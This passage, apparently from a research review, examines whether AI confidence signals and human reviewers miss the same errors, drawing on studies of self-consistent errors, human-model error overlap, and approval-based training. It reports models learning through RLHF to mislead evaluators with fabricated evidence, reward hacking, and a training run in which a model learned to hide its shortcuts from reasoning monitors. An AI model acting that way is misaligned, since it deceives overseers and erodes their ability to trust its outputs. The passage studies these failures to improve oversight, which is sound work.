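Adding a second model helped more. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore ran each answer through a second model, trained another probe on that model's activity, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. When Qwen2.5-72B was the second model for Qwen2.5-7B's science answers, the best weighting put all the weight on the 72B model's probe.

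This is encouraging for human review too, since a person is also an outside check. But the 9.6% figure is based on a strict standard, because the second model had to repeat the same wrong answer in every sample. The second model was also five times larger, so it may have known more of the answers.

### When every checker lacks the same page

Models share many more errors when they all lack the same piece of information. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, wrote questions about documents that give familiar words a special meaning. In one contract, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. The question was whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. A model given only the reporting clause answered incorrectly, but it answered correctly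 once it was given the definition.

Most of the tests of confidence used an invented vocabulary, to control which words had unusual meanings. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong, and on 93 of those (41%) it repeated its wrong answer in all ten further samples. On a subset of 456 questions, disagreement between samples, the entropy of the votes and stated confidence each had an AUROC of about 0.62. For common words with a new meaning, the values were 0.56, 0.56 and 0.46. A model drafted the answer key, and when two other models checked 20 of these questions, both agreed with the key on 18.

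GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available, made fewer errors, but DeepSeek V4 Flash made errors on 78% of the questions that Astra got wrong. If their errors were unrelated, that figure would be 29%. The 78% isn't directly comparable with Tan and colleagues' 9.6%, because Wu and Xiao count any error on the same question, whereas Tan and colleagues count only identical wrong answers that the second model repeats every time. The errors also have different causes. Two models may get different facts wrong from memory, but if neither has the page with the definition, both are likely to use the usual meaning.

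A human reviewer who gets the same extract is in the same position. The reporting clause reads well without the definition, and nothing in it suggests that a word has a narrow sense. A hurried reviewer might not think to look for a definitions section, though a lawyer might. Wu and Xiao tested no people, so this is a guess about reviewers, but it is one of the more plausible ways for a model and a reviewer to miss the same error. Providing the source's own definition is an easy remedy. It raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70% to 97%, whereas asking the model to explain the term from its own knowledge raised it only to 71%.

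Supplying definitions can also improve the confidence signal. Jev is a model that reports a confidence score with each answer. On the invented vocabulary, its scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 without definitions and 0.82 with a short explanation drawn from the source. The explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so some of the gain may come from the different set of errors.

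### Reasoning and newer models

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) isolated the effect of reasoning by using two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without it, using the same weights. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives six wrong answers to a problem, four "12" and two "15", then 14 of the 30 ordered pairs match, or 47%.

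Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five tests. For the smaller model on a mathematics test, it rose from 38% to 51%. The chance also rose on problems where the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning, in all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems. This suggests that the rise wasn't only due to the model getting a different set of problems wrong when it reasoned. Reasoning thus seems to have much the same effect as size did for Tan and colleagues, with fewer mistakes overall but more repetition among those that remain.

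Turning on reasoning reversed one confidence signal in the smaller model. A high token probability on the answer was associated with correct answers when the model didn't reason, but with wrong answers when it did. An operator who turned on reasoning and kept the old threshold would therefore send experts the answers that were more likely to be correct.

Several studies find repeated errors in commercial models, though the evidence varies in strength. *MortarBench* (2026) gave models two sets of documents for each question about a mortgage application. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to get the second version wrong if it had got the first one wrong, and for a Gemini model the ratio was 10.7. *MortarBench* concludes that most errors come from false beliefs, not chance. But differences in difficulty between questions can produce large ratios without any false beliefs. A model that guesses on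 the hardest fifth of the questions, gets half of those wrong, and answers all the others correctly would have a ratio of 9.

Identical wrong answers are better evidence. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to follow paths through an image and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model (47% for GPT-5.4). With so many possible sequences, two random guesses would almost never match.

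Some repeated errors have a shallower cause, such as the order of the answer options. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several people independently gave GPT-4.1 a hard science test with four options per question. On 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for every one of them. But in a follow-up test, shuffling the options changed the content of its majority answer on almost half of the questions, which suggests that it sometimes favored a position on the list rather than a particular claim. Shuffling the options between samples would make errors of this kind show up as disagreement.

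*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when the newest models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, judged whether text contained made-up content, their errors peaked in the highest band of confidence, as did their correct decisions. For another model in the same test, only 10% of errors came with a confidence of 0.9 or more. If a model gives almost every decision top confidence, most of its errors will be in that band even if very few of the decisions there are wrong, so the peak doesn't show how common errors are at high confidence.

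### What low confidence still finds

Confidence signals are still useful. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that judge whether a news article is positive, negative or neutral about a given person or organisation. In the two main collections, the least confident 10% of predictions had 3.2 and 4.4 times the average error rate. In two others, the figures were 2.1 and 2.7. Sending those predictions to an expert is much better than choosing at random, but they contain only 21% to 44% of the errors, so most errors remain unflagged. The classifiers were trained for this one task and were not chat models.

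One confidence signal can also detect errors that another misses. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the small language model that Apple makes available to app developers. The model's stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 out of 100 and did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.47). Most of the answers it gave with near-total confidence were inconsistent across repeated samples. Agreement across five samples was a better signal of correctness, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on arithmetic problems.

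*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. Over 68% of the confident errors persisted across ten further samples, and agreement among the samples was barely better than chance at detecting errors, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.52 for two small models. The spread of probability over the words the model did not choose was a better signal, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73. An operator who relies on a single signal will therefore miss some errors that another would catch.

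*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that models can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when they have the correct knowledge. Lower certainty on such answers would matter for errors that training favors because people like them. *HACK* (2025) puts the share of errors made despite correct knowledge that come with high certainty at 9% to 43%, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. More than half of these errors therefore came with lower certainty, at least in the models tested.

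### Whether people get the same questions wrong

Pandey and colleagues also tried to find out whether users could spot the Apple model's confident errors, but without asking any users. They trained a classifier on 3,019 confident answers, using 15 visible features such as length, hedging and readability. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55, and they conclude that users have no cue to protect them. That conclusion is too strong, because a reader doesn't have to rely on an answer's style. Someone who knows the capital of Australia will reject "Sydney" however fluently the model puts it. The test rules out spotting these errors by how they look, so readers have to use their own knowledge or a search.

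Whether that knowledge helps depends on how far people's errors overlap with the model's. The standard measure comes from Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*. Two parties answer the same questions and count as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Error consistency, usually written κ (kappa), is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

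Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions and a person on 70%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 56% of questions and both wrong on 6%, so they would agree by chance on 62%. If they actually agree on 74%, κ is (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.32. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a negative κ means that each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

With these accuracies, 74% agreement means that the model and the person are both wrong on 12 questions in 100, twice the six expected by chance. The person would therefore get 60% of the model's 20 errors wrong too, compared with 30% of all the questions. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that error consistency is a rescaled covariance, so it is closely related to the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula, but it covers all questions and not just the model's errors.

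Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 image-recognition networks on altered pictures, such as ones reduced to outlines. People tended to fail on the same pictures as one another, and the networks overlapped with one another even more. But κ between people and networks was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures with the texture of a different object. Newer image models overlap more with people, with κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 in *LAION-C* (2025). Pairs of people also varied widely on a visual grouping task in *More Accurate, Less Human*, where κ averaged 0.49 but ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. The tasks are too different to compare these values directly, but a second human reviewer clearly doesn't always make the same errors as the first.

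LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between people and machines on reasoning puzzles in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. How hard a puzzle was for people was only loosely related to how hard it was for models, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.34. The correlations were 0.49 to 0.82 between different models, or between one model at different levels of reasoning effort.

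Yet people and models often made the same kinds of errors, settling on rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. This matters for review because a rule that fits part of the evidence can pass a partial check. Among the errors that LeGris and colleagues could reconstruct, the share that fitted only some of the examples rose from 20% in the weakest setup to 40% in the strongest. In the strongest setup, about another 7% fitted every example and failed only on the test grid. A reviewer with only the examples would have no grounds to reject those. Many of the human errors that fitted some examples fitted the ones at the top of the screen, perhaps because people stopped checking early. Reviewers who do the same would approve a model's rule that fits only the first examples. However, LeGris and colleagues studied people solving puzzles rather than checking solutions.

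### Choosing the same wrong answer

Error consistency does not account for which wrong answers the model and the reviewer give, which matters a great deal for review. A reviewer who wrongly believes the answer is B will still object when the model outputs C, so the model's error gets attention. It is more dangerous when the reviewer makes the same mistake as the model.

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models' answers with students' answers on 3,202 test questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. When a model chose a wrong option, it chose the students' most common wrong answer about 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the wrong options. Models with half a billion parameters matched the students almost as often as models over a hundred times larger.

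Liu and colleagues also compared the probability that a model gave each wrong option with the share of students who chose it. Wrong options with higher probabilities tended to attract more students, but the correlations were modest, at 0.28 to 0.37 when the model chose a letter and about half that or less when the researchers scored the full text of each option. Each question has only three wrong options to correlate, so the individual values must be very noisy. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence for the coincidence claim, because it involves a model's confidence as well as human mistakes.

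Students are not expert reviewers, though, and the models were from 2024. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) suggests that the overlap with ordinary people may shrink as models improve. Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday problems with two possible answers. In one, soup is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Many people and models wrongly said warmer. Across types of problem, one mid-sized model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate than people, at 90% and 87% against 71%, but their errors resembled people's less.

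When a second group of 70 people later returned to some of the problems they had got wrong, they tended to repeat their errors and even to justify them, so the mistakes weren't just lapses of attention. This is the human counterpart of a self-consistent error, and it means asking the same reviewer to look twice may not help much.

### Where professional raters disagree

Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, built models that grade essays from a French language exam and tested them on 961 essays, each graded by nine to 55 trained professionals. These raters agreed exactly 78% of the time on essays that all four models in the comparison graded correctly, 66% on essays that only some of the models got wrong, and 63% on essays that all four got wrong.

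The simplest explanation is that some essays are hard for everyone to grade. But the result is less informative than it looks, because the grade treated as correct is itself pooled from human raters. When raters disagree, that grade is less certain, so a model is more likely to be marked wrong even if its own grade was reasonable. And if all the raters made the same mistake, the mistake would become the correct grade. The data can therefore show where raters disagree, but it can't reveal mistakes they all make, including any that the model shares and no second reviewer would catch.

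Disagreement among raters is fairly good news for an operator who can afford two reviewers per item, because it could flag some errors on which the models were confident. Wilkens and colleagues don't report rater agreement separately for confident and unconfident errors, so the number it would flag is unknown.

### The missing split by confidence

All the comparisons of people and models have the same gap, because they don't show which of the model's errors people share. In the example with a κ of 0.32, the model made 20 errors and the person got 12 of the same questions wrong. Suppose the confidence signal flags ten of the model's errors and misses the other ten. If the person's 12 include all ten unflagged errors, a reviewer with the same blind spots could miss all ten, along with two of the flagged errors. If the 12 include only two unflagged errors, that reviewer could catch the other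 eight. Error consistency is 0.32 in both cases, so even a precise estimate of it wouldn't show whether the errors that escape the signal also escape reviewers.

Liu and colleagues' data could narrow this gap without a new experiment, because they already include a model's probability for each option and the share of students who chose it. Sorting the models' errors by confidence would show whether students make the confident ones more often. If they don't, the case that people share models' confident errors on ordinary exam questions would look weak. If they do, someone would still have to test whether reviewers approve those answers when they see them.

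## Experiments that train models on human approval

Training experiments can help show how a model's confidence signal and human reviewers come to miss the same errors, because researchers can show people the model's work before and after it learns from human approval. Comparing people with a finished model can't show this. For training to cause these shared misses, it must make errors more convincing to people and leave the confidence signal high when the model makes them. Most experiments have tested only one of these effects.

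### Reading and programming against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They chose two tasks whose correct answers they could establish without relying on the participants.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had settled which answer was correct, and the other option was the wrong answer with the most votes. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithm problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

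Wen and colleagues tried three automatic scores as stand-ins for human approval:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model, which learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind.
- Also for reading, a general reward model, which learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies and pick the better one.
- For programming, a simple rule. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked programs with a few easy tests, 2.4 on average, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

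The programming rule correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs for 250 questions per dataset without knowing whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and earned more for correct verdicts.

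| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Human false positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

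People can miss fewer errors despite a higher false positive rate if training removes enough errors, but here accuracy barely changed. Together with the changes in approval and in wrong verdicts, this implies that people approved roughly 8 to 14 more wrong outputs in every 100.

Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators made more mistakes after training (71% to 90%, depending on the set-up), so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people. But three minutes is very little for a passage that takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so readers had to rely on the model's argument. These figures are therefore better evidence about hurried review than about what an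 expert with time would miss.

### How the errors changed

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. Others used invented quotations that had little to do with the question. After RLHF, the arguments defended the same answer throughout, and the invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported its wrong answer with fabricated statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

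The programs changed in a similar way. In one problem, the program must decide whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue, when each person pays for a 25-ruble ticket with a 25-, 50- or 100-ruble note. Before training, the model wrote a program that referred to the two previous customers without checking that there were any, and evaluators easily spotted the mistake. After training, the model's program was still wrong, but it had no such obvious mistake and passed all five tests that evaluators wrote for it.

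In another case, the program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the problem's official tests, and the one it wrote afterwards passed only 26.8%. Evaluators could find the fault in the better program because it was in a short, separate function. The worse program's nested loops were hard to follow, so evaluators relied on tests they wrote themselves, and it passed them all. RLHF had rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, and evaluators then repeated much the same check. A second reviewer who checks in the same way would add little.

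Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for approval. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the stand-in. In the reading task, the models' explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. The persuasive errors therefore came from rewarding something that differed from the truth in ways that people also failed to notice, not from reinforcement learning itself.

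### A probe that found almost nothing

The result most relevant to errors that both confidence signals and human reviewers miss concerns the trained model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried to detect the model's bad outputs with a probe based on earlier work on "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt.

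The original probe needs only two examples, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with yes and once with no. Subtracting the model's internal activity on one example from its activity on the other gives a direction, and the probe scores a new output by where the model's activity falls along that direction. It detected a sleeper agent's flawed programs with an AUROC of 0.993. Wen and colleagues added a small neural network to improve the probe, tried many settings and kept the best result, but on the RLHF model it was still little better than guessing.

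That is some evidence against the idea that training on approval leaves a model's internal representation of the truth intact. However, this probe detects a difference between a true and a false statement about the model itself, and doesn't measure confidence in an answer. That difference happens to separate a sleeper agent's deliberate sabotage from its normal work, but a model that has simply made a mistake may have no comparable state to detect. The probes that helped Tan and colleagues find self-consistent errors were instead trained on answers labelled right and wrong.

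Wen and colleagues recorded how confident the evaluators were, but not the model's stated confidence, token probabilities or agreement across samples. The probe's failure therefore doesn't show whether an ordinary trigger based on those signals would have sent these persuasive errors to review.

### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) argue that much of the effect may come from bugs in the training set-up. Their critique appeared in December 2025 and was later published in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper. They had wanted to build on the experiment, and started by rerunning the reading task with the general reward.

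Their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model supplied with the original code already chose B 88.5% of the time. When they looked for the reason, they found two problems that the paper hadn't mentioned.

The reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could not check the argument against the text and could reward only what sounded right. The model in training was given the story, but the code cut it to a small fraction of its length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the question, and it judged that about 86% to 88% did not. Since the model usually could not work out the right answer, it could improve its score only by arguing more persuasively.

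They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it went from about 52% to about 50%. They found no reward hacking, which they defined as reward rising while accuracy falls.

In a further run with the new model but the old data, with its missing and shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet reward hacking in their sense had already disappeared. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it can't fully explain the falling accuracy. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the original concern, because a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance could still be getting better at fooling people, which is what Wen and colleagues had reported.

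The critique is weaker for programming. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and the model could write at most 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

Chandna and colleagues report that the original authors defended the missing information as part of the design. They argued that real supervisors have limited time and can't check every claim against a long document, and that the human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. The critics answer that those judges had other help working out who was right. The defence is somewhat persuasive for the reward model, since imitating a hurried reviewer is realistic. It doesn't explain why the model being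 trained should also be unable to read the story, although the original authors replied that truncation is common in popular training software.

Nobody has repeated the human study with the corrected model, so its remaining errors could be more or less persuasive than the earlier ones. But there are fewer of them, 28 in 100 instead of 51. If people had approved 46.7% of the earlier errors, as in the original study, they would have to approve more than about 85% of the remaining ones to miss more errors than before.

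The critique doesn't change the finding that people approved more wrong outputs from the models Wen and colleagues trained, and the programming result in particular still deserves weight. But the reading results are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, where the model can usually see the document it is asked about. They fit a narrower claim, that training on approval produces persuasive errors when the model can't find the right answer and the reward can't distinguish it from a wrong one. In the earlier calculation of selection by approval, the lack of a correct competing answer also led to confident errors that reviewers missed.

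The repeated letter suggests that a confidence signal based on agreement between samples might have failed. A model that answers B to almost every question would give the same answer in nearly every sample, so the signal would send almost nothing to review. It would therefore also miss every error that people approved. But agreement would be just as high on correct answers, so the signal would have failed for errors in general, not especially for persuasive ones.

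*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded a model only for how far its message shifted the receiver's beliefs, whether or not the message was true. One set of 1,121 training games restricted the model to a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrications easy to identify. Training Qwen3-4B this way greatly increased its use of false information and misrepresentation, especially when the receiver was hard to persuade. Having more sceptical reviewers set the reward may therefore make the problem worse if they still can't check the facts.

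### What training does to confidence

Early studies of confidence after preference training mostly measured calibration. Kadavath et al. (2022) and Tian et al. (2023) found that RLHF left token probabilities badly calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes two explanations that researchers proposed in 2025. One is that reward models score confident responses higher, correct or not, which makes the trained model overconfident. The other is "preference collapse", in which training for human preference concentrates probability on a favoured answer and leaves too little for alternatives that may be right.

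A higher confidence threshold can compensate for general overconfidence. But if training removes the correct alternatives, repeated samples will give the same wrong answer, and no threshold can restore the disagreement that would have signaled the error.

*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) examined whether confidence still ranks right answers above wrong ones after training with GRPO, a method that generates a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score better than the others. It reports that the ranking got steadily worse as accuracy improved, so a model could make fewer errors while its confidence became a poorer guide to which outputs were wrong. Changing the training objective to also reward good ranking improved both accuracy and ranking in two Qwen mathematics models, which shows that accuracy can improve without making the ranking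 worse.

Training can also damage calibration without flawed human judgment. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on Qwen3-4B with identical data. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate correct answers, produced well-calibrated confidence. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model, made calibration worse. The preferred outputs were the same correct answers, and the rejected ones were random wrong labels or, for some tasks, an empty response, so the pairs didn't reward persuasive mistakes.

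Training on answers that a program can check may similarly affect how certain models say they are. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that this training tends to make models decline fewer questions and state higher confidence, sometimes on wrong answers. So an operator can't assume that replacing human ratings with automatic checks will keep the trigger reliable.

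Current commercial models can also give uninformative confidence figures. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to judge which answer came from a 17-year-old. For five of the six, stated confidence either gave no indication of which judgments were correct or tended to be higher for the wrong ones. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a high figure was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether it was right. The study covers one unusual task and doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

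Preference training can also make a model's confidence more accurate if the preferences concern confidence. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) had a second model revise the confidence reasoning and the score for each claim in a model's long answers, without changing the claims. The revisions lowered confidence in false claims and raised it in true ones. Training the original model with DPO to prefer the revisions reduced its overconfidence in false claims. Because both versions of each answer contained the same claims, the model couldn't satisfy the preference by making its claims more persuasive.

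These experiments only partly support the second link in the argument. Training can weaken confidence signals, and sometimes their ability to rank errors, but none of these studies separates errors that people would approve from errors that people would catch. Even if training weakened the signal equally for both kinds, more errors would be missed by both the signal and human reviewers, because the signal would flag fewer errors overall.

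### Errors that convince several models

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, comes closer to joining the two links, though with AI judges instead of people. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, and the same model judged whether each answer was correct without seeing the official solution. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou had the model answer without long reasoning so that it would make many mistakes.

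Over two rounds, the share of answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou also had models that were not involved in the training judge the answers. The table shows how often each judge accepted a wrong answer.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging its own answers | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
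| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Asking a model whether its own answer is correct is close to the P(True) signal. With the Qwen model's verdict as the trigger, only about 9% of its wrong answers would be flagged after training. The Llama and Gemma judges, which can stand in for outside reviewers, also accepted more of the errors.

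After training, these three judges tended to accept the same wrong answers, with pairwise correlations from 0.29 to 0.38. Even at a correlation of 0.29, Llama would have accepted about 61% of the errors that Qwen accepted and about 12% of those that Qwen rejected. So the claim that missed errors coincide clearly holds here, at least when the reviewer is another language model.

But training doesn't seem to have created that coincidence. Before training, all three judges accepted the same 44% of the wrong answers, compared with the 24% expected if they had made mistakes at the same individual rates but independently. After training, the overlap was 55%, compared with an expected 47%. Shared misses increased because each judge accepted more wrong answers, but the excess over chance shrank, partly because the higher chance rate left less room for it. Language models already tended to accept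 the same wrong answers, and training made such answers more common.

When Zhou rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the judge's approval didn't become inflated. When the training reward required all three judges to approve an answer, the share of wrong answers that all three approved rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge, which had no role in the reward, also approved wrong answers more often.

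Making the Qwen judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one helped far more. The judge then approved 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could still see the proposed answer. Telling it to recompute the answer and reject the proposed one when unsure had still let through 71.9%. A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only a match can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. If it solves 93% of such problems, it can wrongly approve at most 7%.

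This safeguard depends on the judge being capable and making different mistakes from the model. In a programming test, it made the weakest judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, slightly worse because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. A reviewer who shares the model's misconception would reach the same wrong answer and approve it. Much expert work also has no single answer that a reviewer could compare with the model's.

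The training effect also varied. When the Qwen model could reason before answering, it got most problems right, and its approval rate and accuracy differed by only about 9 to 13 percentage points after training. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the model was already 89% accurate, and training didn't push its approval rate above its accuracy. With a Gemma model in the training loop, three of five runs showed the effect. Zhou's strongest result therefore applies to a model that is often wrong and has no better way to win approval than by looking right, like the reading model that couldn't see its story.

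### Training against a warning

A model's written reasoning can also serve as a warning, because the model sometimes writes that it is taking a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that directly targeted this reasoning.

Cheng (2026) quotes the report's results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

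Assuming those features rose in proportion to the shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. A supervisor who counted only the telltale terms would have thought the problem was getting better. Under this pressure, the model learned to write less about its shortcuts rather than take fewer of them.

Written reasoning isn't a confidence signal in the sense used here, so the effect may not be the same size for confidence signals, but the same incentive could exist. If a developer rewarded a model for sending fewer outputs to experts, the model could earn that reward by giving better answers or by reporting higher confidence in bad ones. Rewarding accurate confidence, as in *Think Through Uncertainty*, avoids this problem because unjustified confidence earns no reward.

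The accuracy of a model's confidence is measured against some standard of correctness. If the developer uses reviewers' verdicts as that standard, any error that reviewers approve will enter the training data as a correct answer, and the model will learn to be confident in it. The confidence signal could then look well calibrated in every test that uses the same reviewers, while giving its highest scores to the errors they miss.

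## Experiments in which people check outputs with known errors

The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind comes closest to testing whether people miss the same errors as a model's confidence signals, because it produced a confidence score and human verdicts for every sentence. Most other experiments in which people check outputs with known errors record only human verdicts, but they help explain why people miss errors.

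### People's verdicts on the confident sentences

The 1,918 sentences came from Google's chatbot, then called Bard, in late 2023 and early 2024. The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the first round, 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, rated the same sentences without seeing the AI's verdict. Each sentence received an average of about 5.5 ratings, and the most common rating became the human verdict.

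Jain and colleagues report accuracy for all the sentences and for the 280 sent to people under the 0.62 threshold. The starred figures in the table are calculated from those percentages.

| Sentences | AI accuracy | Human majority accuracy | AI errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | 236* | 372* |
| Flagged: 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% | 111* | 80* |
| Unflagged: 1,638* | 92.4%* | 82.2%* | 125* | 292* |

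(An appendix puts the human majority's accuracy on all the sentences at 84.7%, not 80.6%. That would reduce the human errors among the unflagged sentences to about 213.)

More than half of the AI's errors are in the bottom row, so even if reviewers judged all 280 flagged sentences correctly, overall accuracy would rise only from 89.3% to 93.5%.

If the same people rated every sentence and their verdicts replaced the AI's on the unflagged ones, errors there would rise from 125 to 292. Even if people corrected all 125 of the AI's errors, they would overturn 292 correct verdicts. Even fairly modest amounts of extra review do harm. The benefit of combining people's verdicts with the AI's disappears at a threshold of about 0.74, where people rate roughly 600 sentences. On the 300 or so extra sentences, they introduce about 30 more errors than they fix.

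An operator could instead treat disagreement between people and the AI as a reason for a more careful check. If people caught 77 of the 125 unflagged errors, they would also disagree with about 244 correct verdicts, so roughly one disagreement in four would involve an AI error. That is much higher than the rate among all unflagged sentences, where one verdict in 13 is wrong, but someone would have to rate all 1,638 sentences first.

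### The number that is missing

Jain and colleagues don't report how often people judged the 125 unflagged errors correctly, which is the figure needed to test the coincidence claim. It can't be worked out from the totals, because people misjudged more than 125 unflagged sentences, and these could include all of the AI's errors or none of them.

In a second round of the experiment, people working without help misjudged 38.5% of the flagged sentences that the AI had got wrong and 28.7% of those it had got right. So even among sentences where the AI's confidence was low, the ones it misjudged were harder for people, who erred on them about a third more often.

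Among the flagged sentences, people's error rate on the AI's mistakes was 1.3 times their error rate on its other verdicts. If the same ratio held among the unflagged sentences, individuals would misjudge roughly 31% of the AI's errors there, or 39 of the 125. (This estimate combines individual accuracy from two rounds with different groups of raters.) The 31% is lower than the 38.5% for flagged errors, so the coincidence claim would be false for this task. For the claim to be true, people would have to misjudge at least 49 of the 125, which would require a ratio of about 1.7.

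The link could well be stronger at high confidence. The AI and the people both searched the web, and a widely repeated falsehood could make every run of the AI agree and also convince a person who finds the same pages. But some confident errors may come from a reasoning mistake that the AI makes every time and a person wouldn't make. The 31% estimate is therefore only a weak reason to doubt the coincidence claim. Anyone with the original ratings could replace the estimate with a measured figure by sorting the existing verdicts.

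### What counts as an error

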